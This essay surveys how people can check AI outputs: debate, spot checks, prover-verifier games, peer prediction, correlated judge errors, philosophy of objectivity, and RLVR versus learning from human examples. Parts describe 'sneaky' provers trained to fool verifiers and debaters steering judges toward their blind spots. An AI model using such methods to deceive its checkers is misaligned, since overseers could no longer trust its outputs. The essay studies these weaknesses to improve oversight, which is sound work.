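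The claim about the majority of studies comes from their paper. A judge could correctly accept the claim even if the drug does not work, so the protocol cannot make up for a badly chosen question.

### Spot checks and training for checkability

Debate also needs two systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to expose the other's errors. Chen and colleagues doubt that designers can count on this. They return to a single prover and assume instead that the result is *robust*, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

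Robustness makes spot checks possible. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 small human judgements, the prover predicts all of them, and the conclusion holds if no more than 1 per cent of the predictions are wrong. If more than 1 per cent are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no error is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. In the full protocol, later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover also has to commit to those answers. The number of human judgements needed in the protocol's most efficient version for robust computations depends on the tolerated error rate and not on the length of the computation.

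People make slips, so it is reasonable to require robustness to a few wrong answers. Chen and colleagues suggest achieving this by asking several people or rephrasing the question. But a spot check compares the prover's prediction with a person's answer, so if the person holds a false belief and the prover correctly predicts it, the two will agree.

Designers can also train a system to write arguments that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong ones, that the verifier would accept. They repeated the process in rounds, so each new verifier learned from better attempts to fool it. As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the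 verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

The last result shows that one danger of this method is that the same training produces a system that is good at writing convincing errors. The verifier also needs to learn from solutions that people have marked as right or wrong, so it can pick up the markers' false beliefs.

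### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

*Peer prediction* scores people's answers against each other instead of against an answer key. If the score rewarded only agreement, a physician who had read the trial report would do best to repeat the popular opinion. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by giving high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted.

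Suppose 100 physicians say whether the drug works and also predict how many of the others will say so. Seventy say that it works, and 30, who have read the trial report, say that it does not. The 70 expect almost everyone to agree with them, whereas the 30 know that few colleagues have seen the report. Suppose the predictions average 80 for "works" and 20 for "does not work". The main part of Prelec's score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

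| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 0.70 | 0.80 | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 |
| The drug does not work | 0.30 | 0.20 | ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41 |

The minority answer gets the higher score because it is more common than expected. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions of what others will say. *Bayesian truth serum*, the project page of Prelec's group at MIT, describes these predictions as a way for people to reveal what they know about what others know, and lists medical diagnosis as one application.

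If people start from shared expectations and update them rationally, Prelec's method guarantees that they maximise their expected score by answering truthfully, even if they think they are in the minority. "Truthfully" here means sincerely, so a physician who believes a falsehood should report it. If all 100 physicians wrongly believed in the drug and predicted that everyone else would too, the score would be ln(1/1) = 0, and nothing would reveal the mistake. The calculation would also favour 30 physicians who had read a fraudulent article that few others had seen.

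*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate language models. The participants were three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the only expert was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across 85 subject areas, the larger models received higher scores, and the scores rose with accuracy. The method can therefore rank models much more capable than the expert. But the ranking does not show what happens when all the models have learned the same error, since a shared falsehood can help predict another model's answer as well as a shared truth can.

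### What repetition can and cannot remove

Asking several judges is the simplest way to make human answers more reliable. If five judges each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942.

The vote is right 94 per cent of the time because most individual slips are outvoted by the other judges.

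Now suppose the judges all get the same 15 per cent of questions wrong because they share a false belief. To be right 80 per cent of the time overall, each judge must be right on about 94 per cent of the remaining questions. Even if their errors on those questions are independent, the vote cannot be right more than 85 per cent of the time.

| Number of judges | All errors independent | Shared false belief on 15% of questions |
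|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 85.0% |

A designer who tested individual judges would find the same 80 per cent accuracy in both columns. To tell the cases apart, the designer would have to check whether the judges make mistakes on the same questions, which requires some questions with known answers.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding independent voters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If physicians answer a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five independent physicians is right only 32 per cent of the time.

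Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems' outputs may be more correlated than different people's, because the systems share weights, training data and training methods. Five copies of one model may give different answers because they choose words partly at random, but they will share any false belief the model has learned. The evidence can be correlated too, like the thirty articles that all rely on one study. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post with the same title, existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

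### Allowing for errors that the judges share

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a form of debate that allows for errors people share. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The challenger may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the claimant wins only if it has an argument that survives every such set of replacements.

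In 1985, the claimant might have argued for the heart drugs by asking cardiologists whether fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths. The challenger could have replaced their "yes" with "no", and the argument would have failed. To win, the claimant would have needed separate evidence, such as a trial that counted deaths. The challenger only has to show that the conclusion depends too heavily on the cardiologists being right, without having to persuade them that they are wrong.

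The main difficulty is defining the set of questions that ε is a fraction of. Physicians may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer disputes towards that 1 per cent. A reader of the post also pointed out that the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so the challenger's allowance could be large enough to replace every relevant answer and defeat a correct claim.

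Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This would reveal mistakes that experts can correct with effort, but not those the experts share.

### Rules for limiting a human validator

These protocols and their weaknesses suggest four rules for someone who has to rely on a human judge.

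**The judge commits before seeing the answer.** A physician could write down what a careful trial must measure, and how many patients it needs, before learning whether the drug passed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, which voting cannot remove. In the experiment with digits, committing in advance made lying harder, but only the debaters had to do it. If the judge had to commit too, it would be harder to invent a new requirement after an unwelcome result. Trials sometimes have unforeseen flaws, so the rules should allow late objections but require the objector to defend each one as a separate claim.

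**The judge rules on single steps.** In the hospital example, the judge can read one number without having an opinion about the drug. A dispute about a trial could end in a question as narrow as whether a particular patient had a heart attack before or after joining. But somebody must also check how the steps fit together. If thirty articles rely on one study, the judge should be able to rule on a step such as "article 12 takes its figures from article 3".

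**The judge does not know the source.** The judge should not be more lenient with a claim because it comes from a famous author or a popular AI system. Someone would remove the names of authors and journals but leave the citation links, because the judge needs those to see which sources copied from others. A judge who knows the field may still recognise a well-known study.

**Evidence can overturn a judge's ruling.** A ruling that fewer extra heartbeats means fewer deaths should have been withdrawn in 1989, when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients given drugs to suppress extra heartbeats died more often than patients given a placebo. The system therefore needs to record which conclusions depend on each ruling, so that it can withdraw them together. Designers can also test judges by mixing in questions that measurements have already answered, and stop asking them about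 the kinds of steps they often get wrong.

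## The view that human judgement cannot be taken out

A judge who follows all four rules decides very little, but other people have already decided what to count and which records to trust. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that no design can remove human judgement from checking knowledge.

### People choose the question

A checker can only check what someone has chosen for it to check. A proof checker, for example, checks the theorem as written, even if its author meant something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains, the sociologist Max Weber argued in 1904 that researchers have to select the parts of social reality that matter to them, because it is too complex to describe in full. Medical researchers testing a drug likewise have to choose whether to count heart attacks, strokes or days in hospital.

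Weber also supplied the best reply. He held that a researcher's values determine which questions to ask, but that once a question is fixed, the answer is valid for everyone who seeks the truth. In the terms of the first section, people choose the claim c and the kind of evidence to collect, and then they or a machine reach the verdict V(c, e) on that claim given the evidence e. Separation restricts only the second step. A verifier meets this restriction if its verdict would not change even if everyone changed their mind about the answer while the question and the evidence stayed the same.

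Formal statements pass this test most easily. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives the example of transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. A mathematician may reject the axioms used to prove that these numbers exist, but must still accept that they exist if the axioms are true. People choose the axioms and the theorem, but their opinions do not affect whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

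When people set the question, their false beliefs can still do damage, as happened with the belief that fewer extra heartbeats meant fewer deaths. The remedy is to test the belief itself, but someone has to doubt it first. An AI system might raise many such doubts, including some that no cardiologist had thought of, and people would then have to decide which ones deserved a trial.

### Every test relies on other beliefs

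The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a single theory in isolation. To test Newton's laws against the movements of the planets, an astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, how the atmosphere bends light and how telescopes work. If the prediction fails, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but the astronomer cannot work out which by logic alone.

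In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They attributed this to an undiscovered planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them proposed another undiscovered planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Duhem argued that no experiment in physics decides conclusively between two theories, and that physicists need "good sense" to judge what a result means. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to everything a person believes, including logic and mathematics.

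Bayes' rule shows how much such a judgement can matter. Two physicians each give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the drug works, and then read that the trial found no benefit. To keep the sum simple, assume that the trial was certain to find a benefit if the drug works and the patients took their pills, and certain to find none otherwise. If t is the initial probability that the drug works and a is the probability that the patients took their pills, the probability that the drug works falls to

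t(1 − a) / (1 − ta).

After reading the report, the first physician, who is almost sure that the patients took their pills (a = 0.95), puts the probability that the drug works at 0.10. The second reads the same report but suspects that many patients did not take their pills (a = 0.6), and puts the probability at 0.48.

The physicians can treat their disagreement as a new question and settle it with evidence, such as laboratory tests for traces of the drug in the patients' blood. If the tests persuaded both physicians that a is 0.99, both would arrive at 0.02. The blood tests rely on assumptions too, so testing never removes the need for judgement. But those assumptions are about chemistry, and two people who disagree about the drug can easily agree about them, though they may both be wrong.

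The philosopher Norwood Hanson applied the argument to observation itself. He wrote in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people already believe shapes what they see. At dusk, someone who believes the Earth stands still sees the sun sink below the horizon, whereas someone who believes the Earth turns sees the horizon rise. Readings from instruments also depend on theory. When a nurse reads a thermometer, the number is evidence of a fever only if certain beliefs about thermometers are true, including some the nurse has never thought about.

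These assumptions need not be a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) asks what harm they do if they are correct, since without them the nurse could learn nothing from the number. False assumptions do harm, and so do observers' expectations about the answer when they affect what the observers report. In the 1920s, assistants of the physicist Hans Pettersson watched a screen for faint flashes that would show that silicon and some other elements broke up when bombarded with radiation. They saw flashes, but Ernest Rutherford's team did not see them in similar experiments.

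Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and secretly switched the equipment between its normal setting and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both settings. Chadwick needed some theory to know when particles could reach the screen, but the test did not depend on whether he thought silicon broke up.

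The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experimenters can get stuck in a circle. In the 1970s physicists disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves. To know whether a detector worked, they had to know whether its results were correct, which depended on whether there were waves to detect. Collins thought careers and the interests of the scientific community eventually broke the circle. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, answered that physicists can calibrate their equipment and rule out sources of error. Collins replied that people decide together what counts as reasonable. Calibration does break the circle if physicists can feed the detector a signal of known strength that closely resembles the one they are looking for, though they may disagree about whether the resemblance is close enough.

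The distinction between setting and settling works well for measured quantities. People invented the concept of temperature and the Celsius scale, but lead melts at about 327.5 °C whatever anyone believes. If people switched to another scale, they could convert every reading.

People can still influence a measurement by choosing which results to keep. In 1912 the physicist Robert Millikan was measuring the electron's charge with oil drops. That April he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated the charge it implied, found that it disagreed with his other results, and left the drop out without explaining why. His opinion of the answer decided which evidence counted. An investigator who fixes the rule for excluding results in advance uses judgement only to set the question.

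### Criticism within a community

Some philosophers think that objectivity doesn't come from individual tests at all. Charles Sanders Peirce held in 1868 that people can attain the truth, but that no individual can attain it alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. Helen Longino developed a modern version in 1990. In her account, a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that it allows "transformative criticism", which requires

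- places to publish criticism, such as peer review
- shared standards that critics can appeal to
- a community that changes its practice in response
- equal intellectual authority among qualified members.

On this view, a trial has authority partly because rivals could attack its design and its authors had to answer them. An AI system's output would not be objective if nobody ever criticised it, however accurate it was.

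Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They criticise explainable AI, a field that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complex for people to follow, often by fitting a simpler model to the original. They argue that if the simpler model matched the original completely, people could understand the original directly and would not need the simpler one. If it doesn't match completely, its explanations may be false, and an expert who approves them only gives them undeserved authority.

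Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify an AI system's outputs. Patients take medicines without understanding the pharmacology because they trust their doctors and pharmacists, and people could rely on AI in the same way. The researchers argue that people acquire most of their knowledge by communicating with each other, not by computing from data. In their view, a system that forms knowledge without continuing expert involvement is therefore not yet reliable, even if its reasoning is coherent.

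Afroogh and colleagues' definition of verification has experts test predictions against both established knowledge and real-world outcomes, but these two standards can conflict. If an AI system in 1985 had advised doctors to stop suppressing extra heartbeats, an expert who compared this advice with established knowledge would probably have rejected it because of a false belief. An expert who could compare it with death rates would have accepted it. Afroogh and colleagues partly recognise this problem when they ask how auditors can avoid human-centred assumptions that might blind them to new kinds of machine reasoning.

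Longino's account does show why critics are needed in choosing questions. People who share a belief rarely think of testing it, so a community with varied opinions is more likely to ask the question that exposes a mistake. But criticism alone does not settle the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing guarantees that a more democratic science will produce more reliable theories, and that it is unclear who counts as qualified. Cardiologists in the 1980s had journals and peer review, but neither exposed the harm from the heart drugs.

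There are also questions whose answers are correct because experts agree on them. Psychiatrists decide which symptoms count towards alcohol use disorder and how many a patient must have. If they raised the number from two to three, a patient with two symptoms would no longer have the disorder, although nothing about the patient had changed. Unlike a change of temperature scale, this would change who receives treatment. A clinician can still check whether a patient meets the current criteria. But if the correct diagnosis is whatever most experts would give, it changes whenever they change their minds, so no verifier could meet the condition for separation.

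A designer can sometimes replace a question of judgement with one that measurement can settle, such as whether treatment helps patients who have two symptoms live longer. The new question is useful, but it is a different question, and people still have to agree that it is the one that matters.

Moral questions are harder still. A trial can measure how many people a drug saves and how many people its side effects kill, but it cannot determine whether a doctor may accept that trade-off on a patient's behalf. Even if this question has a true answer, nobody has a way to measure it. The Scientist AI proposal leaves people to decide what counts as harm.

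### Reliable answers without reasons

Another argument is about what it takes to know something. *Reliabilism*, the theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight, even if the believer does not know that the process is reliable. *Reflective justification* also requires the believer to have access to the reasons for the belief. The philosopher Ernest Sosa made a related distinction between animal and reflective knowledge.

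Hila places large language models on the reliabilist side. In this view, they often pass on correct information but cannot say why it is well founded, and people established the reasons beforehand. People also believe most things without knowing the reasons, as when commuters crossing a bridge rely on engineers. But the engineers can examine the reasons for their standards and change the standards when new evidence appears, and Hila argues that human knowledge grows because somebody does this in every field. A model may find a new pattern, but at present the pattern does not count as knowledge until a person can explain why it should hold. Hila worries that people will stop asking for reasons because the models are usually right.

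Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word *epistemia* for the feeling of knowing something without having evaluated it. They accept that human judgement is slow and biased, but point out that the world, other people and institutions keep correcting it. They also claim that a language model has no internal way to tell a true continuation of a text from a false one. Experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues count against this claim, since false sentences made Llama-3-8B less confident in its next correct answer.

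Only some AI systems lack outside correction. Hila's description fits a model that has learned only from text, but not one whose proofs go to a proof checker or whose predictions are tested in a laboratory. Hila's standard for reflective knowledge is also meant to apply to any intelligence, not only to people. The argument therefore supports asking for reasons, but a person need not always supply them.

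A reliable process is enough to settle a single question. Someone who trusts a proof checker without following the proof has no reflective justification for the theorem, but the theorem still follows from the axioms. Similarly, a trial can establish that a drug fails before anyone understands why.

Reasons matter most when someone wants to apply a result to new cases. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had learned patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model could be reliable in one hospital and fail in another with different routines. Its accuracy in the first hospital would not reveal this, but anyone who knew what it relied on could predict the failure. A designer who accepts answers without reasons therefore needs to test them again whenever the conditions change.

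### Recording more human endorsement

If human judgement is unavoidable, one option is to collect more of it. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the fact that models learn habits of reasoning that people never wrote down. These habits include expert judgement but also outdated practices, and no source exists to check them against. The paper proposes turning them into *Knowledge Objects*, each containing a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, its limits, and a record of who has validated it.

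In their example, an AI coding assistant warns that a program with heavy traffic should not manage all its database connections through a single shared object. The Knowledge Object cites 12 reports of failures, and Alice, a senior engineer, endorses the warning for web services. Six weeks later, Bob finds a case where the warning does not apply and adds it to the warning's limits. Later users see Alice's endorsement and Bob's correction, so they do not have to start from scratch.

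This is almost the opposite of the advice to limit human validators. Under the previous section's rules, a judge rules on single steps without knowing who made the claim, whereas Alice endorses a whole conclusion and her name helps persuade the next user. Liu and colleagues call an object "verifiable" if it can record who validated it and with what confidence. Sutton used the word for knowledge that comes with a test that can expose mistakes. A Knowledge Object could be verifiable in Liu's sense without having such a test.

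Liu and colleagues expect the objection that people cannot check everything an AI system produces. They answer that only important claims need expert review, and that 99 later developers can rely on a check made by one engineer, Alice. But if Alice is wrong, those developers inherit her mistake, and any who add endorsements because they trust her create the same problem as the thirty articles that rely on one study. The record could help expose this if each endorser had to state whether they had examined the evidence or only relied on Alice.

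They also argue that people know the ground truth of a task because they worked on it with the AI. This is plausible for a programmer who watches a program fail, but the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs did not know the ground truth, even though they saw their patients regularly.

Their strongest argument is that even if an AI system could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands a claim and takes responsibility for its use. This is a good reason for a hospital to require a physician's signature on a treatment plan, but the signature does not make the drug more likely to work. A designer can record the endorsement as a statement that a named physician made on a certain date, and have the system judge the claim only by the evidence.

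Liu and colleagues report no experiment, but they propose pilots to measure whether validated objects lead to fewer errors than unvalidated material. Such a pilot would also need to compare objects that show the evidence and the endorsers' names with objects that show the same evidence alone. Otherwise it could not distinguish the value of the endorsements from the value of writing the evidence down.

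## Does a system learn better without human examples?

Liu and colleagues want AI systems to record more of what experts endorse, but Sutton expects reliance on people to hold a system back. A direct test would train two systems the same way, except that only one would first learn to copy *human examples*, meaning moves, solutions or explanations that people produced. Rules, questions and answer keys also come from people, but they don't count as human examples here because they define success without showing how to achieve it.

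### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known comparison comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved it by having it play against itself. In October 2017 Silver and Hassabis announced a successor that learned without any human games (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). They explained that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

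AlphaGo Zero begins with a neural network set to random numbers. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search favored and to predict who won the game. The improved network then guides a stronger search.

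In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a self-taught network with one of the same design trained to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. The network trained on human games predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in professional games, and the self-taught one predicted 49.0 per cent. But the self-taught program played much better, and overtook the one trained on human games within a day of training.

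A player's move reflects a belief about which move is best. The network that copied these beliefs more accurately was the weaker player, as Sutton would expect. However, a larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3 per cent of professional moves, so a stronger program does not always play less like a person. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the text, it was the human-trained network, but a table in the supplement lists a lower error for the self-taught one.

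After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This result is weak evidence about human examples, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same games, two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

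AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent. It had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but was first trained on human games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Even this match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used hand-designed features of the position and judged positions partly by quickly playing them out to the end.

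Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. It did not master "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, until late in its training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

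Language models can also practise, if a program checks their final answers. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. The first, R1-Zero, started as a *base model*, which had learned only to predict text, and practised on problems without worked solutions. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would restrict the model, because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work.

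R1-Zero attempted each problem 16 times. An attempt earned a reward r for a correct answer in the required format, and training used the score

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the format. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So if a false belief makes every attempt fail, the problem provides no signal to correct that belief.

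R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model began to write longer solutions, reconsider its steps and try alternatives. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution.

To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, on several thousand examples in a conversational human style before R1 practised. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance. Later stages added more examples and further practice. The table gives scores at four points in the training.

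| Test | R1-Zero (practice only) | R1 after the first examples | R1 after examples and practice | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
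| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |

The first and third columns of scores give the fairest comparison because both models had practised. R1-Zero did better at mathematics and science, while the model that started from examples did better at programming and following instructions. R1-Zero and the final R1 scored almost the same on factual questions, where false beliefs would matter most.

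Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of human examples. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek let it write up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and its performance jumped at that point. The limit in R1's first round of practice was 32,768. The examples were also only partly human. DeepSeek generated solutions with R1-Zero, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had people and another model rewrite them. The results are therefore better evidence about imitating a human style than about imitating human reasoning.

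R1-Zero also relied on a great deal of human text. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, which included much mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

People's beliefs could also enter through the answer keys. DeepSeek's training questions for reasoning included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, a few of them on topics such as health and medicine, where an answer key can be out of date.

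### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human questions and answer keys by having the model set its own tasks. The model writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program, checks that it is safe and always gives the same output, and records that output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model can then practise three kinds of task:

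- *deduction*: given the program and the input 3, work out the output
- *abduction*: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it
- *induction*: given several inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

Running the program settles each answer, so nobody's opinion of it matters. People still chose the programming language and the kinds of task, and the method requires a base model trained on text. The method replaces questions written by people only in fields where a computer can supply every answer, which excludes questions such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

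### Whether practice adds abilities or makes old ones more frequent

If the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, practice may only have made its successes more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this with a measure called *pass@k*. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they made n attempts, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

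pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would all be wrong. If two of ten attempts are correct, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Practice can raise a model's pass@1, its average accuracy on a single attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After practice, the model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 6 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

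Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Models trained with three of the other algorithms in the study matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, so the loss is not inevitable.

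They also checked which problems each model could solve. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME with repeated attempts. The version trained by RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The researchers also tested whether the trained model did worse only because its answers varied less. Making its output as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse.

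Their results for *distillation*, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's written solutions, favour learning from examples, unlike the results in Go. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k, so imitating examples extended what it could do. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained on checked answers, so the result supports learning from good examples but doesn't show that they need to come from humans.

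### Replies from 2026

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions whether making an existing skill more reliable differs from gaining a new one. The probability of finishing a long chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.6. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.6²⁰, about 0.00004, and 256 attempts have less than a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability for each step to 0.95, one attempt succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost always failed before.

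*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested the model on them during training. The model became able to solve a fair number of them, both in mathematics problems like those in the training set and in a separate benchmark. As training continued, it also lost the ability to solve more and more problems that it could once solve, and these losses offset the gains. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

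Luck could account for part of the gain. A model that solves a problem in 0.2 per cent of its attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "unsolvable" problems would be solved on a second test even without training. Running the base model again on the same problems would show how many. Luck less easily explains why pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when the researchers trained only on problems in the hardest group.

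A model must solve hard problems at least occasionally to learn from them. One way to make this possible is a curriculum, which orders problems so that each stage prepares the model for the next. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this extends models' reasoning beyond that of their base models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. Most of its method's advantage came from preserving this ability. It argues that preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and discovering new ones are separate tasks, and that ordinary RLVR mainly does the second.

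Studies of models' internal activity do not agree either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clear by the end. The paper interprets them as new behaviour created by training, though a weak link could have existed from the start. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both findings could be right, since a model can acquire new reasoning behaviour without changing how it represents its errors.

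The evidence suggests that practice mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and sometimes lets a model solve new problems, but if it continues too long, the model can lose the ability to solve problems it could solve before. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their own experiment above ran for 450 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps. The smaller experiments may therefore underestimate what long training does for a large model, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could surpass the base model.

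A loss in pass@256 matters more when there is a verifier. If a proof checker can pick out the one correct attempt in 256, an engineer may prefer the base model, whose attempts are more varied. A patient who asks about the drug gets one answer and has no checker, so pass@1 matters more.

### Why Go is the favourable case

AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, so it could learn from its very first games. A language model that wrote random words would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it would have no successes to learn from.

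Language also offers far more choices than Go. A Go player has at most 362 possible moves, including a pass. A language model typically chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each step, and Yue and colleagues allowed solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. They argue that human text makes learning possible by steering a model towards sensible attempts, but also keeps the model close to that text. An attempt that departs too far from familiar text is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what is familiar.

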